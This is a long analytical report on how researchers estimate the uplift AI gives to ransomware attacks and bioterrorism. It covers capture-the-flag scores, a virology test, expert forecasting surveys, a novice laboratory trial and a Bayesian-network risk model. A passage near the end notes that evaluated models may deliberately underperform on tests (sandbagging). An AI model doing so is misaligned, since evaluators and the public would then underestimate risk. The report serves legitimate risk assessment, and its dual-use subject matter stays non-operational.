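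The tests also resembled ordinary benchmarks more than the plan suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted realistic simulations that measure the time and expertise an attacker saves. For their first results, they used 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges and reported how many the model solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on skills such as avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. An analyst would again have to estimate from these rates how much time and expertise the model would save a real attacker.

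Rodriguez and colleagues identified three bottlenecks in phishing: gathering information about the target, creating the malicious file or link, and getting it to the victim. Their challenges test some of the research and programming skills these steps require, but none of the challenge types they describe involves deceiving a person. An analyst estimating whether an employee would believe the email would therefore need other evidence.

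## Biology: test scores, laboratory trials and epidemic forecasts

Biology researchers have measured some of what cybersecurity analysts have to guess. In early 2025, an AI model matched a team of leading virologists on a written test. That summer, researchers let beginners in a laboratory use the same model and several others, and counted how many succeeded. Forecasters have also estimated how both kinds of results would change the yearly risk of an epidemic.

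### A written test for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and about working out why an experiment has failed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, in which the test-taker must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

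The test covers working out why an experiment failed, which is part of what someone would need to do to make a dangerous virus. Good advice on this could keep a beginner from giving up. But the test leaves out the manual work, and its questions describe each problem the way a virologist would, which a beginner may not be able to do.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a more recent AI model, treats the score as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Beam's evaluators left out the 172 questions that require images, so two published scores on this test may come from very different sets of questions.

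### What experts inferred from the test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen possible AI results, assuming AI had reached that result by early 2026. The table gives some of the experts' median answers. The superforecasters' medians were similar.

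| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Developers keep their models' weights private and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have to check their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards remove about nine tenths of the increase.

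The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The experts estimated a slightly higher risk if a model got a top test score than if half of all non-experts could make influenza. Yet that ability among non-experts would nearly remove one of the main obstacles to an attack, while a top score is only indirect evidence that the obstacle is shrinking. The difference may be noise, but the estimate for the test score should have been much lower. Perhaps the experts assumed that a model with that score would have many other dangerous abilities, or perhaps they answered "somewhat above 1%" for anything that sounded alarming.

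Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

In principle, the experts should then have raised their forecasts to 1.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if the result arrives by early 2026, can give the result at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. So the result should have surprised and alarmed the experts.

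But there are two good reasons to revise the estimate by less. First, experts asked in advance about such an early result were picturing a world where AI progresses much faster than expected, so part of the 1.5% reflects that faster progress rather than the test result. Second, once a model has passed, experts may conclude that the test was easier than it looked.

A later survey suggests that many people did react this way. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the groups were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but it shows no sign of the fivefold increase that the first group had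 forecast for such a result.

### From an uplift result to an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts from a different kind of evidence, a hypothetical trial result. In the trial, AI raises the share of STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) who can synthesise an influenza virus by ten percentage points. Righetti asks how much more likely an epidemic would then be.

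Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, considers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies six factors:

> expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempts per person per year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

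The table gives the first four factors for three groups of people. Arrows show what changes in the AI scenario. The inputs are Righetti's estimates for each factor, and the rows in italics are products of those inputs.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
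| Of these, could also manage it in the real world | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| *Capable people* | *19,500 → 39,000* | *52,000 → 572,000* | *26,000 → 520,000* |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| *Expected attempts per year* | *0.0059 → 0.0117* | *0.0016 → 0.0343* | *0.0003 → 0.0104* |

At baseline, the three groups together make about 0.0077 attempts a year, or one every 130 years. Righetti gives each attempt a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which makes the yearly risk about 0.15%. In the AI scenario, attempts rise to about 0.056 a year and the risk to about 1.1%. He puts deaths at 2.5 million per epidemic, so expected deaths rise from about 3,800 to about 28,000 a year.

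Righetti's own results come from simulations that draw each factor from a range of values. The simulated risks are nearly the same, at 0.15% and 1.05%, but the median death tolls are lower, at 2,000 and 14,000.

#### Where the numbers come from

Righetti estimated the number of people by scaling US degree statistics up to the world and then counting only those who could afford the equipment. For the chance of laboratory success, he relied heavily on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, whose medians implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. He also used an earlier panel of 12 experts, who had estimated 55% to 75% for highly skilled people and 0% to 5% for novices.

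Operational success means obtaining the materials, working unnoticed and releasing the virus. Records of past terrorist plots and general rates of human error suggested that novices would have about a 20% chance of this. Righetti raised this estimate because people who can do the laboratory work are probably more capable than average.

The estimate of the number of attempts has the weakest support. Righetti counted about two comparable cases in 30 years, or 0.01 per million STEM graduates a year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents are about ten times as common, and his estimate of 0.03 lies between the two rates.

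He estimated the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that a known virus could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus and an 80% chance that it spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounded to 20%. He based his estimate of deaths per epidemic on past natural epidemics.

The 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline risk and from 0.15% to 12.75% for the scenario. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They had already read Righetti's draft, so their agreement supports the model less than independent estimates would.

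#### How much comes from the ten points?

The trial result changes only one input, raising it from 1% to 11%. That change alone accounts for roughly a third of the full increase, bringing the yearly risk to about 0.47%. The rest comes from four other changes that Righetti makes by judgement. He assumes that an AI system this helpful would also double the success rate of PhDs and help people with no STEM degree, and that better odds would lead more people in both less expert groups to try. These assumptions are plausible, but a trial on STEM graduates would not test any of them.

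In the scenario's second test result, AI helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. The calculation still leaves operational success unchanged. Righetti expects people who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI to be less capable on average than those who succeed without it, and he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this.

Righetti's report gives three different values of that factor for STEM graduates: 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% for both of the less expert groups raises the baseline risk only from 0.15% to 0.19%, but it raises the scenario risk from 1.1% to almost 2%, because PhDs account for about three quarters of expected attempts at baseline and only a fifth in the scenario. An error in the value for the less expert groups could therefore matter much more after AI than before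 it.

#### Why the gap is shorter

An analyst who starts from a score on the virology test has to assume that the knowledge it measures carries over to practical work, that this knowledge is what beginners lack, and that they can get it from the AI model. A laboratory trial tests all three assumptions together, because the success rate falls if any of them is false. The trial also measures the share of people who succeed, which is how Righetti's model expresses laboratory success.

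The two shares still differ in that people in a trial are paid to turn up every day, while attackers can give up. Righetti estimates that only 32% of attackers who put in one month of effort would continue to three. The trial he imagines lasts three months, but he adds the ten-point gain from that trial to the success rate of all attackers. If only a third of them last that long, the average gain would be closer to three points, unless AI also made people succeed sooner or persist for longer.

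### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run at the nonprofit Active Site between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

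Participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that had done well on biology benchmarks, including the virology test, and used them without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

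The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to the models. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the language-model group.

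The researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a substantial benefit.

#### Nearly everyone expected more

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to predict them. The table compares the median predictions with the figures that Hong and colleagues had used to plan the trial, and with the actual results.

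| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

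Respondents in the earlier survey expected AI to match virologists' test scores years later than it did. These respondents overestimated how much AI with high test scores would help beginners in practice. An analyst can't correct for both errors by adjusting all experts' estimates in the same direction.

#### On a computer, the effect is large

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, including the virology test. Ten participants had no STEM background and alternated between working with and without language models. Another 47 had STEM backgrounds and programming experience, and each worked either with or without the models throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

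Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The study was small, and a few participants found some of the questions from two of the benchmarks online, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the two studies together help show where the benefit is lost. Some is lost when novices use the models, since language models working alone often outscored them, but the novices still got a great deal of correct information. Much more seems to be lost when they try to use that information to complete the work. The figures of 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable, because the first concerns answers to questions and the second finished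 laboratory tasks, but sceptics of written tests would predict a smaller gain in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. A beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and on one task the models often gave wrong answers. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did no better on the cell task, so too little use probably does not fully explain the low success rate.

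### What the trial says about the virology test

The trial is good evidence that an excellent score on the virology test does not imply a large increase in what beginners can do in eight weeks. Everyone in the language-model group had access to o3, which had matched the best virologists on the test. An analyst who used the score to predict a doubling or tripling of success would probably have been wrong.

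The trial is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Because so few people finished in either group, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper limit of the interval for the main result is 2.62 times the internet group's rate (the pooled estimate happens to have the same upper limit), or about 17%, a rise of more than ten percentage points. So the trial does not quite rule out even the increase in Righetti's scenario, although his scenario concerns a harder task.

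The trial also included only beginners. A trained biologist can ask better questions and notice bad answers, so the test score may be a much better measure of how much a model helps experts, who account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never required participants to combine the tasks into one project. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, partly because newer models and better tools could help more.

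Eight weeks may also be too short. In the survey that Righetti used, the median answers implied that 85% of the STEM graduates who succeeded would have worked at it for at least six months. AI might help such people a lot without changing how many finish in eight weeks.

Despite these limits, an analyst can put the result into Righetti's model. The pooled estimate for the three core tasks is that language models multiply success by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying this multiplier to the 1% of STEM graduates who could make the virus raises the model's yearly risk from 0.15% to 0.16%, with a range from 0.14% to 0.20%. The range reflects only the uncertainty in the trial, and the calculation assumes that nobody else benefits and nobody new is tempted to try.

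### How forecasters responded

After learning the result, 65 of the 77 respondents answered Parry and colleagues again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The result surprised most of them, but such a small change is reasonable if they thought beginners contributed little to the risk.

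They also estimated the risk if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%, a little more than double the original 0.3%. In Righetti's model, a fivefold increase in the laboratory success of STEM graduates alone raises the risk by a factor of 1.8. The two figures are close, although one comes from people's overall impressions and the other from multiplying separate factors. Both could still be wrong, because no epidemic of this kind has occurred to compare them with, and Righetti took some inputs from an earlier survey by the same institute.

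The respondents expected modest progress. Their median forecast for the language-model group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the only large laboratory trial is of models that developers have since replaced.

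## Combining the estimates into a total risk

After the second round, the analysts have a best guess and a range from every expert for every factor at every capability level. Murray and colleagues combine these answers in a model that carries the uncertainty through to the total risk. Averaging the best guesses and multiplying the averages would not show how unsure the experts were or how much they disagreed.

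### The ransomware scenario before AI

The human experts worked on the small-company extortion scenario, in which a group of about ten people targets a company with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

A single factor in the baseline can depend on many assumptions. To estimate the number of such groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who use malware supplied by a larger operation and share the ransom with it. They assume that 200 of these are groups of about ten people, that 40% of the groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those remaining get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a range from one to 40.

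Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if the group completes every step in the table below. The experts estimated the effect of AI only for steps with a baseline under 85%, because the others have little room to improve.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Did experts estimate the effect of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | Yes |
| Running malicious code | 50% | Yes |
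| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | Yes |
| Finding valuable systems and data | 85% | No |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | Yes |
| Gathering the data | 90% | No |
| Controlling the malware from outside | 90% | No |
| Sending the data out | 85% | No |
| Encrypting the company's files | 80% | Yes |

The chance of completing all nine steps is about 6.4%. A successful attack then costs the company about $650,000 in recovery. The ransom adds $165,000 on average, because about 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is $550,000. Murray and colleagues round the sum to $0.8 million, which gives

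> 10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

These inputs imply about 13 successful attacks per group each year, or slightly more than one per member. The historical sources in the same report suggest three or four per member, which would make the harm two or three times as large. So the total is quite uncertain even before adding the effect of AI.

### A network with the benchmark at its root

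Murray and colleagues represent the scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Each node has a rule that gives the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it.

The roots of this network are the results on Cybench and BountyBench, each recorded as the hardest task a system can solve. When an analyst sets the BountyBench root to a particular task, the experts' estimates for that task apply to every factor tied to BountyBench. An analyst who is unsure which task to choose can split the probability, for example 70% on one task and 30% on the next. Murray and colleagues put all the probability on a single task for each benchmark in their own results, so their totals don't reflect uncertainty about the hardest task each system can solve.

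The experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming the attacker has completed the step before, so the chances can be multiplied even though the steps depend on one another. The network gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but it can't be used to calculate every probability, such as the chance that one step succeeded given that a much later one did.

Attackers can sometimes complete a step in more than one way. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues use three rules for such cases. Suppose one method works 40% of the time and another works 30% of the time (both figures are invented).

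| Rule | When it applies | Chance of completing the step |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both methods to work | 40% × 30% = 12% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 40% + 30% − 12% = 58% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 35%, if the attacker is equally likely to pick either |

The OR rule assumes that the two methods fail independently. If the same security team would catch both, the true chance is lower than 58%. Leaving routes out of the model has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. Analysts often add a small "leak" probability to allow for missing routes, but the SaferAI team sets it to zero for simplicity.

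### Sampling from one expert at a time

Murray and colleagues treat each expert's best guess as the most likely value, because research on elicitation suggests that people tend to report that value when asked for a best guess. They then fit a probability distribution to each expert's best guess, range and stated confidence.

For a probability, they use a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For a quantity, such as the number of groups, they use a related distribution called PERT. It has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and its mean is

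> (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the number of groups had a most likely value of ten and could not be below one or above 40, the mean would be 13.5. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the range extends much further above ten than below it. The other quantities in this scenario are lopsided in the same direction, so analysts should not estimate the expected harm by multiplying everyone's best guesses.

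The team combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, a method that replaces difficult algebra with repeated random draws:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions at the chosen capability level.
3. Multiply the values to get a yearly harm.
4. Repeat many times and collect the results.

Using a single expert's estimates for each draw keeps that person's outlook consistent. Suppose an attack has four steps, and one expert gives each step a 33% chance of success while another gives each 58.3%. These are the two groups' average estimates for the fourth of the five tasks in the malware pilot. The first expert's estimates imply that the attack succeeds 1.2% of the time, and the second's imply 11.6%. Sampling one expert at a time gives each result half the time, for an average of 6.4%. Averaging the two estimates at each step before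 multiplying would give 4.3%, which matches neither expert's view and hides their disagreement.

The simulated results describe uncertainty about the average yearly harm. If 5% of the draws exceed $1 billion, the experts collectively give a 5% probability to an average above $1 billion. This does not mean losses will exceed $1 billion in one year out of 20, because the simulation leaves out random variation between years.

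One expert with very high estimates can also raise the mean far above what the others believe. If eight experts' answers each imply about $200 million and the ninth's imply $5 billion, the mean is about $730 million. This seems to have happened in the human study, where the mean total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, although it could also be because several experts gave ranges with long upper ends. An analyst who reports only the mean should therefore check how much it changes when each expert is left out in turn.

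### What the nine experts estimated

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated ten factors. Six are probabilities, one for each of the five steps marked in the table and one for the victim paying. The other four are quantities: the number of groups, the attempts per group, the recovery cost and the ransom. Each expert gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds, for a total of 900.

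Between the rounds, superforecasters led an online discussion, much of it about obstacles that have little to do with hacking. Some experts thought the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate was being accepted. The ransomware operation LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could reuse old published ransomware code without joining a group, although victims might not take threats from an unknown group seriously. Another suggestion was that AI might not bring in new criminals, but might lead existing groups to attack more small companies.

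The experts disagreed especially about whether victims would pay. They were unsure whether a system that was good at hacking would also be good at negotiating. Some argued that the two skills used to go together because systems learned most of their abilities from the same general training on text, but that newer training on technical problems had weakened the link. If so, a hacking benchmark has become a worse measure of general capability, and the main justification for using one to estimate payment rates is weaker. Several experts also pointed out that payment often depends on company policy.

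The experts' estimates for encrypting the files changed little at the lower capability levels, then rose sharply. Some gave almost 100% for the hardest tasks, because an attacker who had got that far would already know the network well and have such a capable system to help. Estimates for spreading to other machines varied widely, partly because an attacker can do this by exploiting flaws or by deceiving staff, and a moderately capable system might help only with deceiving staff.

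#### Wider disagreement about quantities

The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities than for probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, the spread grew for quantities but stayed about the same for probabilities.

Murray and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect real uncertainty about what very capable systems would do in the world. They also note that a probability cannot exceed 100%. That limit is very restrictive in this scenario because attackers already succeed at encrypting files 80% of the time, so even perfect AI help could only raise the chance from 80% to 100%, an increase of a quarter. The estimate of how many new groups would form has no comparable limit.

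The stable spread for probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the experts understood those factors better. They may have disagreed just as much about how useful the system would be, but had less room to show it because a probability cannot exceed 100%. It would be fairer to compare their estimates of the chance of failure. An expert who puts the chance of success at 90% and one who puts it at 99% differ by only nine percentage points, but the first expects ten times as many failures.

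#### Experts' uncertainty about their own answers

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts reported more uncertainty when their estimates were far from the others'. For each estimate, they measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's mean. They then calculated each expert's rank correlation between width and distance, which is close to 1 if the widest ranges go with the largest distances and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

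A high correlation looks sensible if all the experts have the same information, because someone who disagrees with eight equally informed colleagues has reason to be less confident. But an expert who has worked on ransomware cases for years might know something the others don't, and would then be right to give a narrow range far from the mean. The correlation can also be high because the factors have different units. Recovery costs in dollars have much larger ranges and distances from the mean than probabilities do, so ranges and distances would rise together across factors unless the analysts first put the factors on a common scale.

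Above all, this test does not show whether anyone's ranges contain the true value. The expert with a correlation of 0.8 would appear to handle uncertainty well even if all nine experts were badly wrong.

One expert gave the same estimate at all five levels for one factor. This is unusual, but it would be reasonable if the factor had nothing to do with the benchmark, which the team suspects is true of the ransom.

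#### The steeper rise for BountyBench

The steeper rise in the estimates tied to BountyBench may reflect the relevance of its tasks or their range of difficulty, but it could also come from the factors estimated from it. These include the number of groups and the attempts per group, which could increase several times over. The factors estimated from Cybench include the ransom and the recovery cost, and the company's size limits both. To test this, the team could ask some experts to estimate the same factor from each benchmark. If BountyBench still produced the steeper rise, the choice of factors would not explain it.

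### How errors multiply

The malware pilot's two groups differed by less than a factor of two on the fourth task, at 58.3% and 33%, compared with a baseline of 25%. If an attack had four steps that each started at 25%, and each group's estimate held for all of them, the increase in total success would be

> (58.3 / 25)⁴ ≈ 30-fold on one reading
>
> (33 / 25)⁴ ≈ 3-fold on the other

So a disagreement that looks moderate at a single step becomes tenfold in the total. The 30-fold increase is possible only if all four steps are difficult without AI. In the ransomware scenario, the five steps that experts estimated have baseline chances of success between 50% and 80%, which multiply to about 11%. Even if AI made all five steps certain to succeed, the overall success rate could rise only about ninefold.

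The quantities have no such limit. If one expert thinks AI would double both the number of groups and the attempts per group, and another thinks it would multiply both by five, their estimates of the number of attacks differ by a factor of more than six (a 25-fold increase against a 4-fold one). The factors experts disagree about most can therefore change the total most, and some of them have the weakest connection to the benchmarks.

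#### Why a shared benchmark makes this worse

Errors in different factors often partly cancel. Suppose the total is the product of four estimates, each equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four estimates are too high, which would make the total about five times too high. In 6 of the 16 combinations, two estimates are too high and two are too low, so the total is exactly right.

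But the errors are not independent when all four estimates come from the same benchmark. If a system has memorised the solutions to Cybench tasks, the experts will overestimate its skill at spreading through a network, encrypting files and everything else they estimate from Cybench. In the extreme case where all four errors are always in the same direction, the total is either five times too high or five times too low.

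Murray and colleagues argue that using a common benchmark helps to capture the connections between steps, because a more capable system should do better at several of them at once. This is true of real increases in capability, but once the analyst has set the benchmark level, the simulation draws each factor separately from the chosen expert's distributions. If an expert is unsure whether Cybench scores predict much about performance outside competitions, that uncertainty affects every factor estimated from Cybench, so either all of them should rise or none should. Drawing the factors separately loses this connection and makes the range for the total risk too narrow.

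Sampling one expert at a time solves part of the problem, because an expert who trusts the benchmark will usually give high estimates throughout. It does not help if all nine experts trust the benchmark too much, or if the test result is wrong.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues discuss an error of the latter kind. Evaluators may fail to bring out everything a system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the estimates too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues suggest adding this possibility to the network, and expect it would then matter more than any other input. Analysts could also account for doubts about the benchmark's relevance by adding a node for how well its tasks represent real attacks, with arrows to all the factors estimated from the benchmark.

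### What the multiplication leaves out

The formula treats the success rate and the number of groups as independent, but a higher success rate could increase the number of groups by making attacks more profitable. At the baseline figures, each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or about $210,000 per member before costs. If AI doubled the success rate and nothing else changed, that income would double, and more people would probably want to join. If the number of groups then grew by half, the total harm would triple rather than double.

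Experts can allow for this when they estimate the number of groups, since they know how capable the system is. But they would have to work out for themselves how much the other factors had changed. Newcomers may also be less skilled than existing groups, in which case they would lower the average success rate while raising the number of attacks. When discussing how attackers run malicious code, the experts noted a similar problem, which is that AI might help weaker groups most, but the improvement would have less effect on the average if these groups carry out fewer attacks.

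The team leaves out how defenders would respond because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. This may be reasonable for a single year, but high losses would give companies more reason to buy better protection. A model that holds defences at their current level will therefore be least reliable when it predicts the largest increases.

The formula also counts each attack as a complete success or a complete failure. If a group steals a company's data but fails to encrypt its files, the attack counts as a failure and adds nothing to the estimated harm. But the company still has to investigate the break-in and may still pay to keep the data private. Leaving out these partial successes makes the estimate too low.

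#### Extreme losses

Rare disasters can make up much of the expected harm. Suppose that 999 attacks out of 1,000 cost $0.8 million each, and the remaining one costs $1 billion because it spreads from a small software supplier to all its customers. The average cost is then about $1.8 million. An expert who pictures a typical attack would estimate $0.8 million and miss more than half of the expected harm.

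Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when losses are distributed like this, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The PERT distribution adds to the problem because it gives no probability to values above a fixed limit. The limit prevents absurd values, but it also excludes the surprising outcomes that decision-makers may care about most.

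People who study AI consider such surprises plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Cyberattacks were among the causes respondents mentioned most often. To estimate the risk of a cyberattack on that scale, analysts would need a scenario in which one attack can harm many organisations at once, because adding up typical attacks on small companies would leave that possibility out.

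### Should analysts ask about the total directly?

Instead of estimating each factor, analysts could describe an AI system to the experts and ask how much damage it would cause per year. The strongest reason to do so is that experts could consider what the formula leaves out. They might expect attacks to surge as profits rise, then slow down as criminals run out of easy victims and companies improve their defences. They might also expect governments to intervene if losses became very large. The formula can't account for most of these changes because it fixes them in advance, though experts may also judge them badly.

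A direct question also lets experts use better evidence than a benchmark score. If a developer has tested a system in realistic networks, it seems wasteful to reduce the results to the hardest Cybench task the system can solve. However, analysts could give experts the same evidence and still ask about each factor separately, so this is mainly an argument against relying on two benchmarks.

The case for narrow questions is that people find them easier to answer and are more likely to interpret them the same way. If one expert expects $100 million in damage and another expects $1 billion, they may disagree about what AI can do, or they may be imagining different criminals and victims. Murray and colleagues found that credible estimates required very detailed scenarios, even though these covered less of the total risk.

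Estimating the factors separately also shows how much each contributes to the increase in risk. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the sum of the logarithms. In the invented example from the start of this report, the number of groups grew by a factor of 1.2, attempts by 1.5, the success rate by 1.4 and damage by 1.1. Their shares of the total increase are about 18%, 40%, 33% and 9%. A defender could conclude that slowing down repeated attempts was worth more than limiting the damage from each success, which a single total would not show. But the shares are only as reliable as the estimates behind them, so a share for the ransom based on cryptography tasks would not be a good reason to spend money.

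Easier agreement among experts is a poor argument for asking them narrow questions. If experts agree about every factor and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine. In that case, the organisers' formula leaves out this disagreement, and the range it produces is too narrow.

The experiments that favour narrow questions mostly date from the late 1980s and the 1990s, and none involved questions about criminals using AI. A few results from biology are more relevant but inconclusive. Forecasters' overall judgement of a fivefold laboratory effect was close to the result of multiplying Righetti's factors. But the panel that rated a good test score as slightly riskier than widespread ability to make influenza does not seem to have thought through the steps.

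#### A direct forecast of cybercrime losses

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a direct question of this kind between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its respondents forecast, under two scenarios, the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert forecasts.

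| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress therefore adds about 52% to losses in 2031. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses under rapid progress would reach at least $93 billion.

These forecasts look low compared with the recent trend. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and roughly doubled over the next three years. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast even for rapid progress. The experts may have had good reasons to expect slower growth, such as better defences, or they may have stayed too close to the latest figure. A single total does not show which explains the forecast.

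Many respondents expected deception through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to be one of the main causes of future losses. Cybench and BountyBench test none of these. Someone answering the direct question can still include them, but a model built on the two benchmarks includes them only if experts guess at them from hacking tasks.

The forecasts do little to help a developer decide whether to release a particular system, because they compare two broad futures without isolating what any one system adds. They also cannot confirm an estimate for a single scenario. The ransomware baseline of $102 million is about half a percent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Even if AI tripled it, the increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes in total losses.

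Analysts could ask the same experts to estimate both the separate factors and the total change in harm. Suppose an expert's estimates for the separate factors multiply to a fivefold increase in harm, but the expert expects harm only to double when asked directly. The analysts could show the expert both answers and ask what explains the difference. If the expert had assumed that companies would improve their backups, the analysts could add that to the model. If the expert could not explain the difference, at least one answer would need revising.

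## Language models as substitutes for experts

The human study produced 900 estimates and covered one of the nine scenarios in the cyber report. To study the other eight the same way, Murray and colleagues would have needed thousands more estimates from people who understand both AI and cybercrime. Such people are scarce and busy, and only nine of the 43 experts invited to the ransomware study took part. The process also takes weeks or months for one scenario.

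The team therefore turned to simulated experts, which cost far less. In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz (a co-author of the cyber report) repeated the ransomware study with language models. Five simulated experts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed both rounds in about 11 minutes, for $11.

### How a simulated expert works

The SaferAI team wrote five personas describing cybersecurity experts and gave each one to a separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the versions that Lorenz and Fritz adapted, the experts are someone who has spent ten years detecting intruders, a malware analyst at an antivirus laboratory, someone who used to work in intelligence, an AI security researcher, and a compliance officer.

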